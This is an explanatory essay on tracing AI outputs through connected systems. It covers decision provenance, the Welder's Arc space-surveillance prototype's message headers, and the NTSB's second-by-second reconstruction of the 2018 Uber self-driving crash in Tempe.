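# Tracing AI outputs through chains of connected systems

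## How AI outputs pass through connected systems, and what tracing them means

Tracing an AI output means following it through the systems that handled it, back to the data and programs that produced it and forward to the decisions that relied on it. This is necessary because AI systems use one another's outputs. For example, one program labels images and another sorts them by label, or a company builds a product on a second company's model and sells it to a third. The person who acts on the final result usually sees only that result. If it is wrong, somebody has to use whatever records the systems kept to find out where the error occurred and, often, who is responsible.

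A *component* is any part of a chain that takes inputs and gives outputs, such as a model, an agent (a model that takes actions by itself), a program, a service or a person. A component is *upstream* of another if it supplies an input to the other, and *downstream* if it relies on the other's output. The *decision chain* is the whole sequence of outputs from machines and people that leads to a decision and then to its effects.

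*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), from their work for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, gives a short military example. One system tracks and classifies objects. Its output goes to a system that prioritises targets, and the priorities go to a tool that pairs targets with weapons. Suppose the classifier mistakes a civilian aircraft for a military one. The prioritisation system may then rank the aircraft high, which is correct given the label, and the pairing tool may pick a weapon well suited to it. Two of the three tools have worked as designed. The officer who receives the final output sees a target and a weapon, and may have no way to see that both depend on one doubtful label.

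### Who runs the parts

How much of such a chain anyone can trace depends on who runs it. Engineers call some of these arrangements a "system of systems", a phrase that, taken literally, also covers a personal computer, since its disk drive and processor are systems too. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, thought the literal sense useless and proposed two tests. The components must have *operational independence*, meaning that each can still do useful work alone if the whole is taken apart. They must also have *managerial independence*, meaning that they actually operate on their own and their operators run them at least partly for purposes other than those of the whole. An air-defence network with no single commander or buyer meets both tests because its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do work separately, whereas a single missile does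 not, however intricate its motor and sensor. The tests don't depend on size or distance, so the network could fit inside one warship and still qualify. It would stop qualifying if a single owner removed everything that let the parts run alone.

Sommerville's *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* restates the managerial test more strictly, requiring that separate organisations manage the systems under their own policies and rules. Separate management makes tracing harder. If one military office buys the classifier, the prioritisation system and the pairing tool, and can change all three together, it has one system with three parts and can decide what each part logs. It can't decide what the classifier logs if the classifier belongs to an ally. Horvitz and colleagues expect combinations like this, including some that no developer planned for. A firm that sends its customers'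 questions to a commercial language model is in much the same position, because the model's provider has other customers, sets its own update schedule and decides what outsiders may see.

Maier argued that the designer of such a system controls little beyond the communication standards its parts share, and that many projects go wrong because the developers believe they control more. By the same reasoning, the history of a piece of data will travel with it only if the people who run the parts agree on a format that carries it. The builders of one space-surveillance prototype did this by listing sources in message headers.

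### Decision provenance

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from, what processed it and where it went. Researchers have long kept such records so that others can reproduce their computations. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes using them to help hold people and organisations to account for what connected systems do.

In their example, a sensor feeds a predictive model, which writes its inferences to a database. A separate process later queries the database and passes the answer, together with another input, to a second model that triggers an action. In a house, the action might be a change in the heating, based on a weather forecast and a wristband's estimate of the resident's mood, each from a different company. If the sensor is faulty, the resulting problem may appear much later and far from the sensor, with nothing to link the two.

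Singh and colleagues say that people mostly lose sight of data once it crosses a boundary, and they distinguish technical boundaries (between programs or services) from administrative ones (between organisations or jurisdictions). At a technical boundary, for example, the second model in the house receives a number without a record of how it was produced. Programmers can add recording code to each application, but it captures only what they thought to record. Alternatively, the operating system can log every flow of data between the applications it runs. This misses less, but it produces enormous logs and can't follow data beyond that machine or platform.

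At an administrative boundary, the records may well exist, but someone else holds them. They may contain personal or commercial secrets. The holder may also worry about them because they bear on its own liability, although a firm that did nothing wrong will want the proof. It can also be unclear who owns the data. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One of them, a consultant on underwater robots, did not know who owned the data when one company's sensor, mounted on a second company's vehicle, took pictures of an energy company's field and a third company managed the data.

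Singh and colleagues want records to show which legal entity each piece of data came from or went to, how that entity processed and used it, and the surrounding circumstances: system settings, what staff did, and any conditions attached to personal data. The records should cover the design of the systems as well as their daily running, because the data used to train a model can include the outputs of other models, and an error can therefore enter a chain months before anyone uses the chain.

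The intended readers of a trace have very different needs. An engineer wants to find the point of failure, and a regulator may want to check whether a company handled data lawfully. An ordinary user may want only a list of the companies involved, and would have no use for a full technical log. Some of these readers are programs. A system could check the provenance of its inputs as it runs and refuse data from an unreliable supplier, or avoid running a model on data unlike its training data.

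Singh and colleagues offer provenance as evidence, and say outright that technology will not "solve" accountability and that technical transparency may not meet the legal concern. They define accountability as apportioning responsibility for what happened and settling which people and organisations owe an explanation, and to whom. A perfect log of data flows would identify the parties, but not what each had promised the others, what the law required of them or whether anyone could enforce those obligations. Their paper is a proposal with no trial behind it, so it cannot show how good the evidence would be in practice.

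### Three questions that a trace may have to answer

People who ask for a trace can want quite different things, and the records that satisfy one request may be worthless for another.

A *backward trace* starts at a result and follows the links to its sources to find what the result relied on. A company that buys personal data needs one before it uses the data for advertising. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data to purposes compatible with those it was collected for, and the buyer may not know what those were.

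A *forward trace* starts at one output and follows it to everything that later used it. A company that must erase a person's data needs this kind of trace to find where the copies went, and the owner of a sensor that has been giving false readings for a month needs it to warn the people who acted on them.

Backward and forward traces both search a *provenance graph*, a diagram or database that links each output to the inputs and process behind it. Both are easy if the graph is complete, but missing records affect them differently. A backward trace requires every component along the path to have recorded what it read, while in a forward trace the output's owner depends on records kept by other people, some of whom the owner may never have heard of.

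*Failure attribution* means identifying the component and the step that caused a failure, which searching the graph cannot do. Singh and colleagues are a little inconsistent about this. Their description of an investigation is rightly cautious: the trace yields only sources "potentially related" to the problem, and auditors must then examine how the makers of each one built it. But in discussing liability, they say that provenance can help identify the system that caused a harm.

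Suppose a log entry records that program B read the output of program A at 10:14 and issued a result at 10:15. The entry establishes that A's output was available to B, but not that it affected B's result. B may have given it almost no weight, another input may have determined the result, or B may have been certain to issue the same result whatever A sent. To show that A's output changed B's, an investigator needs to run the same B again with a different value from A and all other inputs unchanged, then compare the results. This is a *counterfactual re-run*, which means running the chain again with one step changed to see whether the outcome changes. Researchers who study failures in groups of AI agents define the decisive error in roughly these terms.

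A re-run requires much more than a log of who read what. The investigator needs the version of B that ran on the day, its settings and all its other inputs. If B is a language model that picks its words partly at random, one re-run proves little because the outcome might have changed anyway, so the investigator has to run B repeatedly with each value. A system's *observability* is how much of this information an investigator can see, and it tends to be worst at the boundary between organisations. Horvitz and colleagues want military investigators to be able to re-create what happened when a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon unlawfully. They also noted in 2021 that no one had yet developed standards for AI systems' audit trails.

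Sometimes a failure has no single cause. Horvitz and colleagues warn that a failure in a system of systems may lie in the interaction of the parts, often because joining them broke an untested assumption. Suppose the classifier outputs the label "military aircraft" with 60% confidence, but the prioritisation system has no field for confidence and treats every label as certain. A re-run with either the correct label or a prioritisation system that took account of confidence would avert the failure, so both changes pass the counterfactual test. Which of them counts as the cause depends on what each side was entitled to expect of the other under their contracts and specifications.

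### An example with numbers

An invented chain shows how little a user can tell from the final result. A classifier attaches a label to each case, and a ranker uses the label to produce a ranking. The classifier gives the wrong label in 5% of cases. Of those errors, 40% produce a wrong ranking; in the rest, the ranking comes out right anyway. The ranker also makes mistakes of its own, in 3% of the cases whose label was right. The share of wrong rankings is

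0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.020 + 0.0285 = 0.0485,

or 4.85%. For 10,000 cases the counts are as follows.

| | Ranking right | Ranking wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right | 9,215 | 285 | 9,500 |
| Label wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,515 | 485 | 10,000 |

So 200 of the 485 wrong rankings, about 41%, come from the classifier. The user, who sees only rankings, cannot tell these 200 from the other 285.

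A flawless backward trace would lead from each of the 10,000 rankings to a label and then to the classifier, whether the ranking was right or wrong. The provenance graph therefore has the same shape for the 300 cases in which the ranker received a wrong label but still ranked correctly as for the 200 in which the wrong label caused a wrong ranking. To tell these cases apart, an investigator must get the true labels from a source outside the chain.

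The share of failures that came through the classifier, 41%, can differ from the share that a perfect classifier would prevent. If the classifier made no errors, the ranker would receive 10,000 correct labels. Assuming the formerly mislabelled cases are no harder than the others, it would still get 3% of the 10,000 wrong, which is 300. That is 185 fewer wrong rankings, or about 38% of the original total. The reduction is 185 rather than 200 because the ranker would have got about 15 of the 500 mislabelled cases wrong even with the right label. Two companies arguing over who should pay could each pick the percentage that suits it.

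Another hazard that Horvitz and colleagues list is that improving one model may make the whole chain worse. Suppose a new classifier in the invented chain errs in only 4% of cases, but 60% of its errors lead the ranker to produce a wrong ranking. The classifier then causes 240 wrong rankings and the ranker causes 288. The total rises from 485 to 528, an increase that an evaluation of the classifier alone would miss.

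### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

The chain described so far has known links and fixed error rates, but real chains often have neither. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper by Google engineers on why such systems cost so much to maintain, includes *entanglement* and *undeclared consumers* among the risks.

Entanglement results from how models learn. During training, a model learns how much to rely on each input given all the others, so changing one input changes how it uses all of them. If the ranker's makers retrain it on labels from the new classifier, it may also start to treat its other inputs differently, and the 3% error rate on correctly labelled cases no longer holds. This makes attribution harder, because attribution needs a comparison in which only one step changes. An investigator can swap one label given to a finished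 ranker and observe the result. But swapping the classifier before training also changes the ranker, so the investigator can't trace a different output to a single step.

Undeclared consumers are systems that use an output without its owner's knowledge. Suppose the classifier's makers write its labels to a shared file, and another department builds a fraud detector on that file. The makers' list of users is now incomplete, and so is any forward trace that relies on it. When they rename a category, the fraud detector starts making errors, and the people who run it will probably look for the fault in their own code first. Horvitz and colleagues sensibly ask for documentation of the connections and dependencies between systems, but nobody can document a connection they don't know about. A log kept by the shared platform might record the fraud detector reading the file, but not if the detector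 uses a downloaded copy.

People can be undeclared consumers too. Bosch and colleagues interviewed an engineering lead at a retail bank who called the lack of traceability there a "significant issue" because staff were copying AI-generated content into their work with no record of where it came from. Once someone has pasted a paragraph into a document, it looks like any other text, and a backward trace from the document ends at the employee. This is one person's account of one bank, and the study, which chose its interviewees for variety, does not measure how common the practice is. Bosch and colleagues also rate traceability on a five-step scale, from organisations that cannot reconstruct an AI decision at all to those with a full end-to-end trace. In all eighteen interviews, the top step was still an aspiration.

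## A space-surveillance prototype that records the source of every message

Welder's Arc is a prototype battle management system for space. It uses sensor data to assess whether objects in orbit are hostile and recommends responses to a military operator. The US Space Force's Space Domain Awareness Tools, Applications and Processing Lab (SDA TAP Lab), which opened in Colorado Springs in 2023, assembles the system from algorithms contributed by companies, universities and government bodies. In *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab's Prototype Battle Management System*, Pratti, Bagchi and Latif (2025) counted more than 80 participants early that year. They describe seven subsystems that exchange data in complicated ways, while the operator sees only the final recommendation. The three authors work for Space Protocol, a company that helped to design the message headers, and nearly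 all the public detail about how the system traces messages comes from them and their co-authors.

In *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System*, Latif, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) take their method from NIST IR 8536, a draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for tracing parts through manufacturing supply chains. They give the example of an electricity grid operator deciding whether to trust a chip inside its equipment. Each company that handles the chip adds a record linked to the previous one, so the operator can follow the links back to the chip's maker.

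Space Protocol first meant to trace satellite parts in this way. Latif, Pratti and Bagchi (2025) explain in the first version of *Data and Decision Traceability for the Welder's Arc* that they could not get the data from public sources, so they applied the same principles to messages. Recalling a message differs from recalling a chip because any number of algorithms can read the same message, while a chip ends up in one device.

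### One bus in place of many calls

The algorithms used to call one another directly. With 100 algorithms, there are 9,900 possible pairings of caller and recipient (100 × 99), and a complete history would need a log of every call, from programs belonging to dozens of organisations. Now the algorithms post their results to a message bus, a shared channel that any of them can read. The bus runs on Kafka, which is widely used open-source software. Each message is posted to a named topic with a fixed format, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives it. Autonomy Global's *Space Domain Awareness*, a trade report on one of the lab's demonstration days, reports over 100 formats.

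The lab therefore controls the communication standard, which Maier thought was the only thing the designer of such a system could control. Latif and colleagues want the standard to require every algorithm to list its sources.

A producer doesn't need a list of who reads its messages, which makes components easy to swap but also allows the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues warned of. Any algorithm that posts a result has to list the messages it used in the header, so these consumers are recorded, but a program or person that reads a message and posts nothing will not appear in the headers.

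### What the header contains

Pratti and colleagues publish one sample header, from a message in which Space Protocol uses the sensor's calibration data to correct a raw optical observation of a satellite.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| messageId | a47c5d8f-… | Unique identifier of this message |
| messageTime | 12:34:56 UTC, 6 December 2024 | Time of the message |
| messageVersion | 0.0.1 | Probably the version of the message format |
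| subsystem | ss0 | Subsystem that the message came from |
| dataProvider | spaceprotocol | Organisation that produced the data |
| dataType | ss0.data.eoobservation.calibrated | Kind of data, here a calibrated observation |
| dataVersion | 0.1.0 | Probably the version of the data format |
| dataPayload | Satellite number, raw and calibrated positions | The data itself |
| messageHash | 35443c… | Fingerprint of the message |
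| traceability, internal | Type, identifier and hash of the raw observation | Parents on the bus |
| traceability, external | Address of the calibration service, the query (sensor and time), hash of the answer | Sources outside the bus |

A *hash* is a short string that a program calculates from data, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different string. The header in the paper's first version had no hashes and no payload. With each parent's hash in the header, an investigator can check that the observation now on file is the one the calibration program listed.

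Even the sample values show how a header can help. The raw observation's own time works out to 19:56 UTC on 5 December, and the calibration query is timestamped 12:34 the next day, more than 16 hours later. The values are surely placeholders, but if they were real, an investigator would want to know whether anyone had adjusted the sensor in between.

Pratti and colleagues write that each message's metadata includes the algorithm that produced the data, but their sample has no field for it. The sample gives the organisation, the subsystem and the type of data, which identify the algorithm only if the organisation runs just one of that kind. It also has no version number for the program, so an investigator who wanted to re-run the calibration with a different input would have to ask Space Protocol which version was running that day.

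### Searching backwards and forwards

The backward trace starts from the message in question.

1. Put the message on a list of messages to examine.
2. Take a message off the list and read its header.
3. Record a link to each of its parents.
4. Add each internal parent to the list, unless it was on the list before.
5. Treat each external parent as an end point.
6. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

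The search is bound to end, because an algorithm can list only messages that already exist and so the links cannot form a loop. If P(m) is the set of parents of a message m, internal and external, then the set of all its sources is

A(m) = P(m) ∪ A(p₁) ∪ A(p₂) ∪ …,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the parents in P(m), and an external source has no parents of its own.

The forward trace follows the links in the opposite direction. It finds the messages that list m as a parent, then the messages that list those, and so on. This is harder to do from headers, which list parents but not children, because when a producer posts a message, nobody knows who will use it. A forward trace therefore requires either searching every later header or keeping an index that works in both directions. It can also start from data outside the bus. If one sensor's calibration data for 6 December turns out to be wrong,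 the search starts with every message whose external section contains that sensor and date.

Pratti and colleagues illustrate the backward trace with an apparently hypothetical scenario in which a satellite breaks up and the system then discovers a new object. The data passes through several algorithms, including ones that calculate orbits and screen for break-ups. The trace starts from the new object and goes back through messages and components in several subsystems, identifying external data sources along the way, until it reaches the request that triggered the investigation of the break-up.

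That request explains why anyone was looking, but the object's orbit was calculated from the observations. Both count as ancestors of the result, and the entry for a parent has no field for the part it played, so the reader has to work this out from the type of data.

### The same record in PROV terms

PROV is a general vocabulary for provenance, published in 2013 by the web standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Pratti and colleagues do not use it, but translating their header into PROV makes the omissions easier to see. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing, such as a file. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

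| PROV term | In the calibration example | In the header |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Calibrated observation, raw observation, calibration data | Yes |
| Activity | The run of the calibration program | No identifier |
| Agent | Space Protocol | Yes, as the data provider |
| "Used" | The run used the raw observation and the calibration data | Only by inference |
| "Was generated by" | The run produced the calibrated observation | Only by inference |
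| "Was derived from" | The calibrated observation came from the raw one | The parent link, if the parent mattered |

PROV distinguishes "used" from "was derived from", while the header has a single kind of link for both. Pratti and colleagues define a parent by whether one process consumes another's output. They call the resulting relationship causal, but consumption alone doesn't establish causation.

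In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm for "uncorrelated tracks", which handles observations that match no object in the catalogue, takes in tracks and observations and produces four outputs. If every input the run consumes counts as a parent of every output, an input that affected only one output is still a parent of all four. A backward trace from one output will then return observations that did not affect it. The headers also don't prove that the four outputs came from the same run, because the run has no identifier.

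### What an operator could see

In February 2025 Pratti and colleagues planned to store the headers in a graph database, which lets programs follow links quickly. An operator would select a decision and see its chain as a diagram. Latif and colleagues later claimed that their software can reconstruct a chain within milliseconds in a graph of a million nodes, but they reported no test of this.

Even if the claim is right, people may read a full trace too slowly to use it. If every message had three parents and no two messages shared one, a trace six levels deep would contain 1,093 items. An engineer could work through them after an incident, but an operator with minutes to respond could not. A program could still use the graph to answer narrower questions in time. Suppose two algorithms both flag an object as a threat, and each seems to confirm the other. The program could trace both alarms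 back and compare their sources. If both depend on the same telescope observation, the operator has much less evidence than two independent alarms would provide.

Latif and colleagues propose a chat program, built on a large language model, that could answer operators' questions, such as why the system preferred one sensor to another. It would retrieve the relevant records and write an answer with links to them. They accept that such a program needs safeguards against made-up answers. It would also add another component to the end of the chain, and the operator would have to open the records to check its summary, which would take up the time the chat was supposed to save.

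Latif and colleagues also want the system to flag doubtful steps automatically. A *surrogate model* learns from past records to predict a component's output for a given input, and raises an alert when the actual output differs from the prediction. They trained surrogates on six months of data, with over 100,000 tracks, to predict the quality scores of orbits calculated from uncorrelated tracks. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.94. On real data, the surrogates detected declining performance 15 to 30 minutes before the usual monitoring did, and in a test with adversarial inputs they detected 94% of the anomalous results.

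This is the most concrete evidence in either paper, but it doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught 100%. A surrogate also learns any errors a component has always made, so it would treat them as normal.

### Gaps that look like sources

Not all the algorithms were on the bus yet when Pratti and colleagues wrote. An algorithm outside the bus can still supply an answer to one on it through a direct call. If the contributor lists the call, the answer appears in the header as an external source. The backward trace stops there, as it would at a telescope, even though several more algorithms may have contributed to the answer. If the contributor forgets to list the call, the source does not appear at all and the trace still looks complete.

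The bus cannot fill these gaps automatically. Latif and colleagues write that it captures data without any change to the algorithms, but they also rely on each algorithm to document its own sources. The bus can copy every message that passes through it, but only the algorithm has information about which messages it used. Kafka does track how far each subscriber has read, so the lab could at least catch a header listing a message its program had never received.

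Another problem is that external sources can change. If an investigator repeats the calibration query a month later and the service has since revised its data, the new answer will have a different hash from the one in the header. The investigator will know that something has changed, but cannot recover the old numbers from the hash or re-run the original calibration. Keeping a copy of every answer would solve this, but would require more storage and perhaps, for commercial data, the supplier's permission.

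Latif and colleagues say the system will let people replay past scenarios with modified parameters, which would amount to a counterfactual re-run. Replaying a scenario requires the original algorithms, many of which belong to the vendors. A surrogate could replace a missing algorithm, but it would only approximate the original's output, and it is likely to be least reliable on unusual inputs, which are the ones investigators tend to care about.

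### Forged records and unwelcome readers

A hash protects well against accidental changes, but a forger who alters a message can calculate a new hash. The forgery is detectable only if a later message already contains the original hash. The newest messages, including the recommendation in front of the operator, therefore have the least protection. Pratti and colleagues do not specify which fields the hash covers. If it covers only the payload, a forger could replace the list of parents without changing the hash.

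A *digital signature* is harder to forge. The producer calculates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who sent the message and whether it has been altered since. The sample header has no field for one. In the later design, Latif and colleagues add signatures and record a cryptographic commitment to each message (a value, such as a hash, that fixes its content) on a permissioned blockchain, a ledger that several approved organisations hold jointly so that none of them can rewrite it alone. One reason for using the blockchain is that Kafka's administrators can delete messages or let them expire. The commitment would show whether a surviving copy of a message is authentic, but it could not be used to recover a message that no one had kept.

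Latif and colleagues use signatures that should withstand quantum computers, citing the danger that adversaries will collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. That danger doesn't apply to signatures, which don't keep anything secret. The signatures are still worth using because they protect against future forgery.

The hashes in their sample header are also only 128 bits long. Finding two different messages with the same 128-bit hash takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which a state could carry out. If the working system uses hashes of that length, a dishonest contributor with such a pair could record one message and later produce the other in its place.

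A signed message can still be wrong. A faulty sensor with a valid key will sign false readings, and a program can sign an incomplete list of sources.

An accurate and complete record is also a security risk, because an adversary could read it. Rhet Turnbull, who works with the lab for the contractor Leidos, said in ISS Tracker's *Tracking the next SDA challenge*, reprinted from an April 2026 SpaceNews article, that government users sometimes want to look at an object without anybody knowing. The trace in the break-up example leads back to such a request. Someone with access to the whole graph could learn which objects the Space Force was watching and with which sensors, and could work out which input to corrupt to change a recommendation.

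Turnbull added that many of the companies in these experiments lack clearance for classified work, and that some are foreign. The lab could restrict each contributor to its own messages and their immediate parents, much as NIST's framework establishes trust one step at a time, and reserve full traces for cleared investigators. But then a contributor that found a fault in its own algorithm would have to ask the government to run the forward trace to find out who had relied on it.

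### The move towards operations

At a demonstration day in April 2025, the lab's program manager, Major Travis Pond, said the audience would see what was possible "without a program of record", meaning without a formal acquisition programme, according to Kane's report for the Space Force's Space Systems Command. The lab has since moved closer to operations. In March 2026, Erwin reported in *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* that the command had placed the lab under Kronos, a programme to modernise the software that space battle managers use. He also reported that more than 400 companies had taken part in the lab's work over two years. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Collin Greiser, wanted to move more of the lab's tools into Kronos over the following 18 months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Wants to Get Battle Management Tools from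 Lab to Operations Faster*.

The lab is growing. DVIDS's *USSF expands Space Domain Awareness Accelerator through Texas Space Commission grant*, an official release of February 2026, announced $9.27 million for a branch at the University of Texas at Austin, enough for six rounds of development with 180 teams in total. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force, UT Austin Open BMC3I TAP Lab Texas* later reported that the branch would handle early research and that teams wanting to continue their projects in Colorado would go through a separate selection. Erwin, DVIDS and ExecutiveGov discuss the lab and its tools in general without mentioning Welder's Arc, so it is unclear whether Kronos will adopt the headers. If it does, the chain will run from uncleared companies into classified systems.

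It will also end with a person, and the published header has no field for recording what that person does. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a design for analysts who use AI to search computer-security logs, lists more to record, including the initial request, the user's identity, any approvals and the analyst's final decision. Latif and colleagues partly address this in their later design. The chat program would draw on records of operators' commands and the reasons for them, and the system would learn from the information that operators dismiss.

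Neither Pratti and colleagues nor Latif and colleagues report testing the tracing with operators, and nobody appears to have published such a trial since. Latif and colleagues cite a companion paper on civilian rocket launches as live exercises, but it covers the battle management system as a whole. Researchers could test the trace itself by giving operators a series of recommendations, some with an error planted far upstream, and showing the trace to only half of the operators. They would need to count the sound recommendations that operators rejected as well as the faulty ones they caught, because a diagram full of doubtful-looking sources might lead people to distrust every source.

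## The 2018 Tempe crash: a chain recorded second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving software and employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The car's computers logged how the software classified Herzberg, where it predicted she would go and what it planned to do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the log to build a timeline in tenths of a second. The NTSB published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

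Welder's Arc relies on dozens of contributors to list their own sources. In Tempe, one company ran almost the whole chain and recorded it centrally, so investigators had a nearly complete *execution trace*, the step-by-step record of one run of a system.

### The parts of the chain

The chain began with a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. *Object classification* software combined their data and labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). *Path prediction* software then estimated where the object would go, using its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of following the lane. *Motion planning* software then adjusted the car's speed and steering to avoid anything whose predicted path crossed its own.

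Two safeguards were outside this software. One was the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo sells with the XC90, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. The other was the safety driver, Vasquez. Uber required its safety drivers to watch the road with their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal.

### From detection to impact

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

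| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | None; software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None for her; car plans to slow for a right turn |
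| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Steering plan no longer possible; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
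| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, about 6 mph slower than three seconds earlier. According to the log, it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, a slowdown the software had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who had only the speed record would probably conclude that the software had braked late for Herzberg. The software did plan a slowdown for her, but so late that the NTSB could not tell whether it had started before Vasquez took the wheel.

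### How each new label discarded the past

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. The prediction went wrong because the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed.

After each change of label, the software had only one position for her, which gives no speed or direction, so it relied mostly on the new label to predict her path. The label "other" had no goal assigned to it, so the software treated her as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, as traffic in that lane normally does. But she was walking across the lanes. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path, and the next change of label deleted the earlier positions that showed they were wrong.

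The published measurements allow a rough estimate of what that evidence was worth. The road was 51 feet wide, including two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and a 4-foot bicycle lane, so the left through lane began about 20 feet from the median. Herzberg was 10 feet from the median at 5.6 seconds and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. Her speed was therefore about

10 feet ÷ 1.7 seconds ≈ 5.9 feet per second.

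The car's own lane began 13.6 feet further on. At the same pace, she would reach it 2.3 seconds later, 1.6 seconds before the impact. According to the log, she was partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before the impact. If the software had treated both positions as belonging to the same object, it could have predicted the conflict by extending a straight line through them while the car was still 243 feet away.

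Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not near one. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only while it continued to label her a pedestrian. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers during tests, and Uber's training course prepared them for this, but the company had not accounted for jaywalking in the software.

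### Why nothing braked

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber explained that the software, still in development, might otherwise brake violently for hazards that did not exist.

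If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, although police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have prevented this collision. Braking could build up by at most 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Based on a calculation from the logged speeds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² per second.

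Volvo's emergency braking didn't depend on any of these rules, but it turned off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual document from the same investigation. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent one. Both problems came from joining the two products, not from a defect in either. Uber later fixed them by moving its radars to a different frequency and working out with Volvo which system would have priority, so that both could run at once.

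Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. With emergency braking alone, the car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by giving her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This is close to re-running the crash with one component switched back on, but the simulation comes from the manufacturer and assumes perfect sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection could avoid or soften a collision. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, produced better evidence by driving a standard XC90 at the correct speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

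### What the safety driver was shown

Vasquez had a tablet that displayed the route and the car's movement. The software did not alert her until one second after it first classed the situation as an emergency, which left 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after the software warned her that it was disengaging.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The camera facing her showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

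Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log contained no interaction in the last 19 minutes. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Herzberg becomes visible in the video from the forward-facing cameras only two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it considerably brighter than it looks in the video, so the video is poor evidence of what a person could have seen.

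### What the log established

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but its log showed a series of uncertain labels. Using the log and Uber's account of its design rules, the NTSB identified the choices that let those labels affect braking: discarding the history, giving jaywalkers no goal, suppressing braking for a second, not braking hard when doing so would only reduce harm, and turning off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. Investigators needed both the logged values and the design rules, which a bare provenance graph would not have included.

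The investigators depended on Uber for both the data and a playback of it. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving group and a Volvo director were members of the investigation's automation team. Volvo's own recorders confirmed Uber's figures for the car's motion, but the report names no second source for the classifications. Even with cooperation, reading the log took time, and the preliminary account differs from the final timeline. In the preliminary account, as reported by Fortune (2018), the system identified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. In the final timeline, the first label is "vehicle", from the radar, the labels alternate, and the emergency begins at 1.2 seconds.

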